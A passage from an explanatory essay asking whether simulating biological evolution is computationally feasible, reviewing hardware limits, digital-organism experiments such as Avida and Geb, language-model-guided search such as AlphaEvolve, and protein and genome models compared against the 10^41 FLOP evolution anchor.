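Reversible computers could in principle use even less energy. Today's chips lose nearly all the energy stored in a transistor each time it discharges, whereas a reversible circuit would recover most of it for the next step. Ho and colleagues note that this would require a substantial redesign of the hardware and is very hard with present chips. Reversible circuits also have to charge and discharge gradually to avoid losing energy as heat, which slows them down. A reversible computer might therefore reduce energy use enough to make the simulation feasible but run each step more slowly, so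 it would be better suited to simulating a huge population than a long history.

A commenter on the forum essay *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* is less optimistic, expecting a few jumps to better technologies but no return to steady doubling. The commenter thinks a tenfold gain over present chips would extend progress by about a decade, which is a reasonable guess. Such a gain would be very valuable for most uses of computers, but it would only reduce the gap for this simulation from 12.3 orders of magnitude to 11.3.

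Energy from beyond the Earth would help much more. The Sun gives off 10^29 joules about every four minutes, so a civilisation that could collect a large share of that energy could perform 10^41 FLOP even with today's chips. Nobody can predict when that would happen by extrapolating GPU sales, because it would depend on building an industry in space.

Suppose engineers reached the estimated efficiency limit for 16-bit arithmetic and powered the simulation with 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, nearly 90 times the power humanity uses today. The simulation would perform about 1.6 × 10^37 FLOP a year and take around 6,000 years to reach 10^41 FLOP.

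## What have evolving programs achieved, and does more computing power make them more complex?

Forecasts based on hardware assume that evolution on a computer would keep producing more complex organisms given enough processing power. Researchers have run small experiments with evolving programs since about 1990, and a few have tested whether bigger runs produce more complex programs.

### How a digital organism works

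A digital organism is a computer program that copies itself with occasional errors and competes with other programs for memory or processor time. The ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, the first influential world for such programs, and published it in 1991. Ray wrote a single ancestor program, 80 instructions long, that only copied itself into free memory. Copying errors produced variants, and those that reproduced faster became more common.

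Tierra's programs could run one another's code, which led to behaviour that Ray had not written. Some programs lost their own copying instructions and used a neighbour's instead. Others evolved to capture processor time from these parasites and use it to copy themselves. In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 feature article, the physicist Chris Adami calls Tierra "a proof of concept" because it showed that programs can evolve.

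Adami wanted something closer to a laboratory experiment with bacteria, so he and his students wrote Avida. Each Avida organism is a list of instructions with its own simulated processor to carry them out. To reproduce, it copies the list into new memory one instruction at a time. A copying error replaces one instruction with another chosen at random, as *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism* explains.

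An experimenter can also reward particular abilities. Avida gives extra processor time to an organism that reads numbers from its surroundings and outputs the correct result of a calculation on them. That organism then copies itself sooner than its rivals, so the instructions for the calculation spread.

### Two Avida experiments

Adami and colleagues used Avida to test whether physical complexity, the information a genome holds about its environment, rises over time. They kept 3,600 organisms on a 60 × 60 grid in an environment that never changed. Genomes were always 100 instructions long, and most of the ancestor's instructions did nothing. Each copied instruction had a 1% chance of error, so offspring had one new mutation on average.

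Complexity rose in steps. At each step, a useful mutation appeared, its carriers took over, and a few instructions that had been free to vary became essential. To measure one step, the team compared the dominant programs at generations 2,991 and 3,194. They tested mutants of each program to find out how many changes it could tolerate, including a billion mutants with eight changes each. They estimated that complexity rose from 49.4 to 55.0 instructions, though other ways of counting harmless changes give increases between 3.0 and 6.4.

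Avida has 28 kinds of instruction, so each instruction in a genome holds at most 4.8 bits. The step therefore added about 27 bits over 203 generations, or 0.13 bits per generation. That is well below the limit of one bit per generation, even though the team chose a period of unusually fast change. At the end of the step, the genome held about 33 bytes of information, out of a maximum of 60 bytes for a genome of 100 instructions.

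The second experiment, which Richard Lenski and colleagues published in 2003, concerned a single difficult ability, computing the EQU function. EQU takes two strings of binary digits and returns a 1 wherever they match. Avida's organisms had only one logic instruction, NAND, which returns a 0 when both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five NANDs in the right arrangement, and the program has to store the intermediate results. According to *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, the experiment examined how selection for intermediate steps affects the many possible routes to EQU.

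Lenski's team rewarded nine logic functions and gave larger rewards for harder ones. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. The team then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward, and it evolved in none of them.

No single simpler function was essential, because populations could evolve EQU in different ways. The first programs to perform EQU differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but they also depended on many earlier mutations, some of which had been harmful when they first appeared.

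This is good evidence that selection can build a complicated ability when the steps towards it are useful in themselves. The result also depended on the experimenters, who chose the nine functions and ranked them by difficulty. Once a population could perform EQU, there was no harder function it could be rewarded for performing.

### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start with an ancestor that a person wrote. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google showed that self-copying programs can also arise from random code. They filled a computer's memory with random programs, joined them in pairs, ran the joined code and split it again. The rules didn't reward copying, but eventually a program happened to write itself over its partner, leaving two copies that could do the same to others. Replicators emerged both in a minimal programming language and in machine code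 for the Z80, a 1970s processor.

Francesco Cicala and colleagues gave such programs problems to solve in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, the 2026 experiment with 32-byte programs described earlier. The first replicators to spread were long chains of instructions that copied two bytes at a time and filled the whole program. A much shorter kind later replaced them, using a Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These replicators can be as short as four bytes, which leaves 28 for other purposes.

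A four-byte replicator could arise by chance. Four particular bytes come up about once in 4.3 billion random tries, and mutation altered about 8 billion programs over a million rounds. This is a much easier start than life had, because the processor does nearly all the copying.

The team then disabled the block-copying instruction, and the programs evolved a loop that copies one byte at a time. A working example takes 11 bytes. Finding 11 particular bytes by luck would take about 3 × 10^26 tries. Unless a vast number of other sequences would have worked, the population must have reached the loop in smaller steps. The loop took much longer to spread than the four-byte version.

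For the problem-solving part, Cicala and colleagues divided the population into 32 groups, or niches, of 16,384 programs. Each niche had to calculate a different polynomial, such as *n*² + *n*, for whole numbers from 0 to 15. The Z80 can't multiply, so the harder polynomials required loops. A program that gave correct answers had a better chance of interacting with a partner, but it still had to copy itself. One time in twenty, the partner could come from any niche.

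In the runs with isolated populations, all 524,288 programs worked on the same polynomial, so each task had 32 times as many programs as a single niche. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all of them among the simplest, and partial credit for near misses didn't help. The linked niches did far better with the same total amount of computing, but they needed the right amount of contact. Niches with no contact solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials such as 2*n*, and when half of the pairings could cross between niches, performance on the harder tasks fell.

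The links helped because programs that had solved one task could migrate and become the starting point for another. The best order of tasks wasn't obvious in advance. When the team gave the whole population a series of tasks that began with *n*, *n*² and *n*³, it did poorly on the harder ones. It did markedly better with a series that followed the ancestry of earlier solutions, beginning with 2*n*, *n*² + *n* and 2*n*² + *n*.

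*Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) found another effect of population structure. Its 16,384 random programs spent energy on every instruction and could steal it from their partners. Programs that interacted only with their immediate neighbours evolved more complex replicators than those that interacted at random. When some places received more energy than others, the randomly mixed populations collapsed into simpler programs.

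None of these programs is complex by biological standards, and 32 bytes leaves little room for improvement. In an extended version with 64 niches, some programs computed sixth-degree polynomials.

### A trillion generations in two years

At Avida's pace on one processor, a trillion generations would take about 137,000 years. The large chips that Moreno and colleagues used are vastly faster:

| System | Population | Speed | Time for 10^12 generations |
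|---|---|---|---|
| Avida on one processor | 10,000 | 20,000 generations a day | 137,000 years |
| Wafer-scale chip, 2024 | 16 million | About 1 million a minute | 1.9 years |
| Wafer-scale chip, 2026 | 226 million | 8,750 a second | 3.6 years |

The newer run has fewer generations per second but about seven times as many births. Moreno and colleagues simulated more than 10^15 births in ten minutes, which would take one processor running Avida about 15,000 years.

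Even so, the second row of the table doesn't mean that complex life could evolve on a chip in two years, because evolution in the 2024 experiment could change only the number that represented each agent's fitness. The rest of the 128-bit genome recorded the agent's generation and ancestry, so it couldn't encode any abilities, however long the experiment ran.

Self-copying programs would run far more slowly on the same chip. If each of its processors held 32 organisms and ran Avida as fast as an ordinary processor does, which is a generous assumption, there would be 200 million births a day per processor. The population would go through about 6 million generations a day, so a trillion generations would take about 440 years. Simulating organisms with bodies, or with anything like real chemistry, would take much longer.

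### Geb and the logarithm

*Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb* (Channon, 2019) directly tests the value of computing power by enlarging one evolving world and measuring the effect. The world, Geb, is a two-dimensional grid of simple simulated animals. Their genes determine how their neural networks develop, and the networks control how they move and interact. Geb has no built-in score for success, so an animal's survival depends on what the others do. In earlier runs, the animals evolved following, fighting, fleeing and mimicry.

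Geb was a good candidate because it had already passed a test of open-ended evolution. The test compares how long genes persist in a simulated world with how long they persist in a copy where survival is random. The world passes if genes keep appearing and lasting longer than they would by chance. According to Channon, Geb was the first artificial system to pass this test and is the only one to have passed a stricter version.

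Two settings limit the complexity of Geb's animals. The length of the world caps the population, so a grid 20 squares long holds at most 400 animals. The other setting caps the number of neurons in each animal. Channon tried world lengths from 10 to 80 and neuron limits from 20 to 160, with 20 runs for each combination. He measured an animal's complexity by counting the different genes involved in building its neural network. The largest set of experiments took years of computing time and included billions of births per run.

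Raising either limit alone soon stopped helping. A bigger world didn't produce more complex animals if their brains had to stay small, and larger brains didn't help in a small world. When both limits rose together, complexity kept rising, but only with the logarithm of scale:

**maximum complexity ≈ a + b × log(scale)**

Here *a* and *b* are constants, and doubling the scale means doubling both the world's length and the neuron limit. Each doubling adds the same number of genes, however many the animals already have. Even in the largest worlds, the most complex animals had fewer than 20 genes on average.

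Under this relationship, exponential growth in hardware produces linear growth in complexity. Doubling the scale allows four times as many animals with twice as many neurons each, so each step of the simulation needs at least eight times as much computing. If computing power doubles every two years, an eightfold increase takes six years. After *t* years, scale has then grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/6), so its logarithm, and therefore complexity, grows in proportion to *t*.

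Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best animals have 15 genes and each doubling of scale adds two more:

| Genes in the most complex animal | Extra computing needed | Years at one doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 times | 15 |
| 30 | 6 million times | 45 |
| 100 | 10^38 times | 255 |
| 500 | 10^219 times | 1,455 |

For comparison, the minimal cell Syn3A has 493 genes, although a gene in Geb isn't equivalent to a bacterial gene. In this example, each additional gene nearly triples the work, so the work grows much faster than in the earlier examples of genome growth, where doubling the genome multiplied the work by a fixed factor. No plausible hardware could provide the computing in the last two rows.

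The result needs confirming over a wider range. Each setting varied only eightfold, which makes it hard to tell logarithmic growth from a slowly rising power of scale, under which complexity would grow much more in the long run. Complexity may also scale differently in other simulated worlds. Channon thinks logarithmic growth would be enough to evolve more complex behaviour than artificial life has shown so far, but that reaching anything like nature's complexity in a feasible time will almost certainly require complexity to grow faster with scale.

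### Where evolution in computers levels off

Geb kept improving as its limits rose, but Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues (2025) state in *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* that most artificial evolutionary systems reach plateaus in complexity.

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured the complexity of programs that evolved in Tierra. Tierra can give each program processor time in proportion to its length, so that long programs aren't at a disadvantage. In a run of 6 billion instructions under this rule, programs grew from 80 instructions to as many as 526. Standish estimated complexity by finding how much of a program could change without altering its effect on other programs. The original program had a complexity of about 70 instructions, while a program of 397 instructions from the second half of the run had a complexity of only 34.

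Tierra's programs had therefore grown much as the lungfish genome did, by adding material that did nothing. Standish acknowledged that the run wasn't especially long and useful complexity might take longer to accumulate. A longer test would take a lot of computing, because measuring the complexity of the 26 types of program he studied had already taken nearly eight years of processor time. He thought that Tierra and Avida produce a variety of organisms at first and then exhaust the possibilities of their simple environments.

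A more recent experiment shows why apparent breakthroughs at large scale need careful checking. *Hash Chemistry* (Horiguchi and Sayama, 2026) studies a model in which organisms are connected clusters of coloured cells on a square grid. A fixed formula gives each cluster a score, and when two clusters compete, the higher-scoring one copies itself over the other, with occasional mutations.

On grids up to 300 cells wide, typical clusters stayed at two or three cells even after 20,000 steps, though new patterns kept appearing. But at a width of 320, half of the runs ended with giant clusters, which could contain tens of thousands of cells and spread across much of the grid. This looks like the result an advocate of more computing would hope for, because much larger structures appeared once the grid was big enough.

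The edges of the grid caused this by cutting off parts of growing clusters. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges, giant clusters appeared in 29 of 30 runs, including runs on grids only 200 cells wide. A higher mutation rate also produced them on small grids. Large clusters won mainly because they covered more cells, so the program selected them for competition more often. Average scores tended to fall as clusters grew. The clusters became bigger, but there is little reason to think they became more complex in any useful sense.

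Larger simulated worlds can still produce structures that smaller ones don't. Michel and colleagues study Flow-Lenia, a simulated world in which matter flows across a grid and carries its own rules of movement. They reran selected worlds at six sizes and seven durations. Some of the larger worlds developed organised structures bigger than an entire world of the original size. This shows that size affects what can form, but not that evolution would keep producing new forms indefinitely.

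### Yampolskiy's survey

In 2018, Yampolskiy asked why nobody used evolution to write ordinary software. He found no case of a program evolving from scratch, without human help, that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. The successes he examined were mostly improved solutions to particular problems. One review he quotes found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

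His most vivid example is a system called AI Programmer, which took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi". The program also contained some broken code. Printing "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations, about a thousand times as many for a message eight times as long.

Yampolskiy also thought that most of the field's progress came from using more computing to search more possibilities, as one would expect from random search. He considered several explanations for the lack of evolved software and decided that the main one was the amount of computation required. His survey is now partly out of date because language models can revise programs in an evolutionary search, though these models have already been trained on a great deal of human code.

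### Too little computing, too poor a world or the wrong rules?

Moreno and colleagues argue most directly that computing power is the main limit on digital evolution, because its small populations make rare innovations less likely. They compare the field with neural networks, which became far more capable as researchers trained larger ones on more data. Perhaps digital evolution will also behave differently at a much larger scale.

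If 10^42 cells have lived on Earth, even the chip's 10^15 births are fewer than one for every 10^26 cells. An experiment this small can't show that a larger one would fail.

The comparison with neural networks has a weakness, though, because researchers could measure steady gains from scale on small networks before anyone paid for large ones. Digital evolution has few such measurements, and the most direct one, from Geb, shows gains that shrink quickly relative to the computing power they require.

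There is better evidence that the environment matters. Avida's populations evolved EQU only when simpler functions earned rewards. In *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, Auerbach and Bongard (2014) evolved the bodies of virtual creatures that had to move around. When they penalized extra complexity, creatures in complex environments evolved more complex bodies than creatures in a simple one. Other organisms can also provide some of the pressure toward complexity. In the Avida experiments reported in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, programs evolved more complex traits alongside parasites than without them.

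Yampolskiy doubted that poor environments were the problem, because the internet and virtual worlds such as Second Life are already very complex. But an evolving program benefits only from features it can detect and use, so complexity that a person sees may make no difference to it. Ray's experiment with Tierra suggests that access to a rich environment isn't enough. He spread Tierra across a network of computers, hoping for a burst of new forms. Standish reports that many-celled programs survived there, but that Ray's team hadn't achieved the growth in complexity they wanted.

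The remaining explanation is that these worlds have the wrong rules, a problem that neither a larger world nor a different environment can fix. The linked niches support this, since they outperformed isolated populations without any extra computing. *Hash Chemistry* offers a smaller example. More kinds of cluster appeared when clusters competed only with others nearby, and the outcome sometimes depended on the particular pair, than when every contest was global and followed one ranking. Channon suggests looking for the still unknown rules that would let evolution produce its own major transitions, as when cells joined into bodies and began to reproduce as a unit.

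On present evidence, the environment and the rules look like more immediate obstacles than computing power. Experiments of the same scale have succeeded or failed depending on the rewards or the contact between populations, while enlarging a world without changing its rules has produced slow gains or none. Computing power could still become the main limit later, because richer environments take more computation to simulate.

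Existing hardware could test more rigorously whether more computing power makes evolving programs more complex. The newest wafer-scale chip has 44 gigabytes of memory. If each neuron took ten bytes, that would be roughly enough for a version of Geb 16 times as long as the largest one so far, with 1.6 million animals and up to 2,560 neurons in each. This is four doublings of scale, so at two genes per doubling, the logarithmic rule predicts about eight more genes. A much larger increase would be the first strong sign that small scale was what had limited digital evolution.

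## Can designed search replace most of evolution's work?

A programmer simulating evolution doesn't have to copy nature's method. Shulman and Bostrom point out that natural selection is a wasteful way to produce intelligence because it isn't directed at that goal. They thought a better-designed search might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but admitted that they had no good basis for choosing between these figures. They estimated that the argument from evolutionary algorithms might require a reduction of as many as 30 orders of magnitude.

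If a better search cut the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP by 5 orders of magnitude, the Colossus 2 data centre would still need about 21 million years at full speed. If it cut the total by 10 orders of magnitude, Colossus 2 would need about 200 years. If it cut the total by 25, a single H100 chip would finish in ten seconds.

### Where the savings could come from

The most obvious way to save computation is to select only for intelligence. In nature, a cleverer animal may leave fewer offspring because a larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. In very dangerous surroundings, most animals die before they can benefit from learning. Suppose differences in intelligence account for 1% of the variation in reproductive success, which is a correlation of 0.1. A breeder who selected equally strongly on intelligence alone would then raise it ten times as much per generation. That would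 cut the number of generations needed by a factor of ten, or more if natural selection for intelligence was weaker or sometimes favored less intelligent animals. However, the breeder would need a reliable test of intelligence.

Graded tasks can save far more work. In the earlier example of a search for sixty correct letters, rewarding each correct letter cut the number of tries from about 10^36 to at most 180. But nature's tasks were partly graded too, since a crude eye is better than none. A designer saves work only where natural selection didn't reward the intermediate steps, and has to know which steps to reward. Avida's experimenters could reward simpler logic functions on the way to EQU because they already knew how to build EQU.

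Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. If 90% of mutants fail, an experimenter who could recognise them in advance could do a tenth of the testing. A quick check would achieve most of that saving. If a full test takes 100 units of work and a check that catches every failure takes one, the average work per mutant falls from 100 units to 11. Some of this saving also occurs in nature, because many fatal mutations kill an embryo long before it has used an adult's share of resources.

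The largest saving for neural networks comes from gradients. A network's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and its gradient lists how a small change in each one would affect the score. Testing a billion parameters one at a time would take a billion runs. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient by working backwards through a single run, which takes about twice the work of the run itself, so training can adjust every parameter at once. In this example, it reduces the computation per step by between eight and nine orders of magnitude.

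The saving can be much smaller in practice. In 2017, Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI trained networks to play Atari games by changing all the parameters at random and favouring the changes that scored well. They matched a standard gradient-based method on most games with only 3 to 10 times as much data. The gap was narrower because the standard method had to estimate its gradients from noisy play. Gradient-based methods also need a score that changes smoothly. Deleting one character from a working program usually breaks it, and a gradient can't show how to turn a dead organism into a live one.

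These savings overlap, so multiplying them together would overstate the total. For example, training a network with gradients already avoids most fatal mutations, so skipping them would save little more.

### Letting a language model choose the mutations

Another inefficiency Shulman and Bostrom mention is that natural selection makes no use of similarities between mutations. After a thousand mutations of one type have failed, another of that type is just as likely to occur. A language model trained on a lot of code can partly predict which changes tend to work. Researchers have therefore built systems that use a model to generate changes and selection to test them.

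*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these systems, built at Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, code that automatically scores any candidate. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of past programs and their scores. It shows a few of them to a language model, which suggests edits to one. The evaluator runs the edited program, usually on easy tests first to eliminate bad candidates early, and AlphaEvolve adds the result to the database.

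The team tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where a method from 1969 takes 49. The program that found this differed from its starting point by 15 mutations.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, typically needed millions of samples from a language model, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. But each AlphaEvolve test can use about 100 hours of computing, whereas FunSearch's tests had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor. If both use their longest tests, a thousandfold cut in the number of tests reduces the total computation only about threefold. AlphaEvolve's advantage is that it can work on problems whose tests were too slow for FunSearch.

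Designed search still depends partly on luck. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found FunSearch's headline result, so an experimenter would need about 35 runs on average to get it once.

When Novikov and colleagues removed selection by giving the language model the same starting program every time, results on both test problems were clearly worse. But selection can be very simple. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) describes a method that keeps only the best program so far and calls a language model once per round. The method broke ten records for packing circles, for $28.

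The strongest recent results concern programs for quantum computers. Researchers can't run the candidate programs because existing quantum computers are too small. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) avoids this problem by using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Researchers specify what a correct program must do and how to count the resources it uses, and teams of AI agents look for programs that use fewer resources, along with proofs that they work. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) explains that the teams work separately and compare ideas every four hours, much like the linked niches in the digital primordial soup. They reduced the resources needed for one simulation of nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8 and made a widely used mathematical routine 290 times faster.

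Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 worked in a similar loop of proposals and scores. The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study* reports that in seven of eight tasks, its circuits were smaller and used fewer resource-intensive operations than the best published designs. A combined measure of the two fell by a factor of between 4.1 and more than 9,100. Claude tended to use familiar approaches, so the researchers made it develop several in parallel.

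### Has anyone now evolved useful software?

AlphaEvolve easily passes one part of Yampolskiy's 2018 test, which requires software that would take a programmer at least an hour to write. One of its early products, a rule for assigning jobs to machines, recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has since proposed a circuit for the company's next AI chips and raised the share of power-grid problems that a neural network could solve from 14% to over 88%.

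AlphaEvolve doesn't meet the other two conditions, which were to start from scratch and to work without human help. The starting program can be very crude, with functions that only return a constant, but the language model can already program. People also have to decide what to reward. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions.

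*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems. About 30% of the lines that the models added were identical to lines the same lineage had already deleted. On mathematical tasks, most of the late progress seems to have come from adjusting numerical settings. The team took 15 programs from partway through the runs and adjusted only these settings, using 24 tests for each program. In 13 cases, the result matched or beat the best program from the whole run.

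The runs had 100 rounds, yet the winning program was typically four to six edits away from the starting program, compared with a trillion generations of evolution on Earth. Each edit can contain a whole idea, such as a different search method, whereas a typical mutation changes one letter of DNA. Making such large changes is the clearest way so far to escape the limit that generations must run one after another, but it works because the model has learned those ideas from people.

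People can now use evolution to produce valuable software, which they could not do when Yampolskiy wrote. But this gives little evidence about whether unguided evolution would do the same with more computing power.

### Did a protein model simulate 500 million years?

Biologists have trained similar models on the products of evolution. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common types. A protein language model learns which amino acids tend to occur together by filling in hidden ones in natural proteins.

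*Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes et al., 2025) describes ESM3, a model that EvolutionaryScale trained on 2.78 billion proteins. The team asked ESM3 for a new green fluorescent protein, a type of glowing protein first found in jellyfish, and gave it the few amino acids that produce the glow and part of a known structure. The model generated many candidates, and the team made 88 in the laboratory. Several were about as bright as natural versions, but the team chose one that was about 50 times dimmer and much less like any known protein. Starting from that one, ESM3 generated a second set, which included a protein about as bright as those in nature.

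The new protein, esmGFP, has 229 amino acids, and 96 of them differ from the closest known fluorescent protein. To convert this difference into time, the team compared fluorescent proteins from corals and their relatives, using biologists' estimates of when those animals' lineages separated. Natural proteins that differ this much belong to lineages separated by more than 500 million years of evolution.

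The 500 million years therefore describes how different the proteins are, expressed as the time evolution would take to produce that much difference. ESM3 did not simulate any organisms, generations or ancestors. The figure also doesn't measure how much selection it took to produce the differences between natural fluorescent proteins, since many of them probably had little effect on survival.

It is also only one protein. Each choice among 20 amino acids holds at most 4.3 bits, so the 96 changes hold at most about 415 bits. The functional part of the human genome holds up to a million times as much. Over the same 500 million years, evolution turned early animals into fish, birds and people.

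Other models work on DNA directly. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. It can predict with over 90% accuracy whether variants of BRCA1, a human gene linked to breast cancer, are harmful. Such predictions can replace part of a fitness evaluation and take less computation than simulating a cell. Evo 2 also generated sequences as long as the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, but its developers checked those only by computer.

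Later in 2025, Samuel King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They first trained the models further on nearly 15,000 related viral genomes, then tested about 300 designs in the laboratory. Sixteen worked, and some outcompeted the natural virus used as the template. A success rate of about 5% is remarkable, since random changes to a genome so often make a virus nonviable. However, the template's genome has only 5,386 letters, and the virus relies on a living bacterium to copy it. Testing the designs in real bacteria also meant that no one had to compute the chemistry that determines their fitness.

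### How does AI training compare with the evolution anchor?

Companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train leading AI models. One of the largest public estimates is Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Newer models probably used more. A generous upper estimate for one site is about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, which Colossus 2 could perform if it averaged 40% of its top speed.

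| Training run | FLOP | How many times smaller than 10^41 |
|---|---|---|
| ESM3 | 1 × 10^24 | 10^17 |
| Evo 2 | 2 × 10^24 | 5 × 10^16 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^14 |
| Colossus 2 for 100 days | 5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^13 |

Current models are therefore at least 13 orders of magnitude below the anchor, yet they do work that would be impressive from any evolved program. In the quantum study, Claude worked for 53 hours on one hard step in a code-breaking algorithm, with only an initial brief and occasional prompts to think more broadly. It found a design that uses 17 times fewer operations than the smallest previous one but needs 12% more qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits).

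This is strong evidence that producing intelligence requires far less new computation than Cotra's upper bound of 10^41 FLOP. It also supports Moravec and Chalmers, who argued that engineers could match what evolution had done. It gives much less support to the argument from evolutionary algorithms, because developers train these models mainly with gradients.

### Who did the work?

The main objection to reading the table's 13 or 14 orders of magnitude as search savings is that these methods start with results that evolution and people had already produced. Language models learn from text and code that people wrote using evolved brains, and ESM3 and Evo 2 learn from sequences that have survived selection. Engineers with the same computers but no data from living things could not have trained any of these models.

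Pelleriti and colleagues found a small example of this. Of nine types of edit, the one most often followed by a better score was adding an outside software library, in other words bringing in code that people had already written. (There were only 104 such edits, and it was the type that the automatic labelling identified least reliably.)

The total computation behind a language model depends on how much earlier human thought and evolution one counts. About 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years, or roughly 10^9 seconds, all human thought would total about 10^35 FLOP. Adding all of that to a language model's own computation would still leave the total a million times below the anchor of 10^41 FLOP. Including the evolution of the human brain as well would bring back the whole 10^41.

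Designed search can sometimes succeed without borrowing human knowledge of how to solve the problem. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone by playing against itself, and within 24 hours it played better than any human. Every game gave it an exact score, and its opponent was always at its own level, so the difficulty rose as it improved. Few problems outside games offer both advantages. Models that do start from human knowledge can still find new answers, such as the 48-multiplication method, which was not in any textbook.

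The objection doesn't matter for some goals. A laboratory that needs a fluorescent protein only needs it to glow, and someone who wants an intelligent machine can use the world's libraries without re-running the evolution that made them possible. But the objection is decisive for someone who wants to learn how likely complex life is to evolve, because a model trained on the results of evolution can't provide an independent estimate.

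| Method | Repeating Earth's history | Evolving comparable complexity | Producing one chosen thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct selection and graded tasks | No, because the rewards would change the history | Helps with early steps, if someone knows them | Yes |
| Gradients | No | Could train the brains of simulated animals | Yes, if the score changes smoothly |
| Evolution guided by language models | No | Could help design worlds and rules | Yes, for software with an automatic score |
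| Protein and genome models | Could estimate the effects of some mutations | Little use in an invented chemistry | Yes, for proteins and very small genomes |

Recent progress helps least with evolving something as complex as an animal in an artificial world. Such a world has no fossils, genomes or libraries for a model to learn from until its own organisms produce them. Open-ended evolution also has no final target, so an evaluator can't score each organism by how close it has come. A designer could instead score whole worlds by how long they keep producing new forms, and let a language model propose changes to their rules. Every test would then be a long evolutionary run, so evaluating fitness would take about as much computation as it possibly could.
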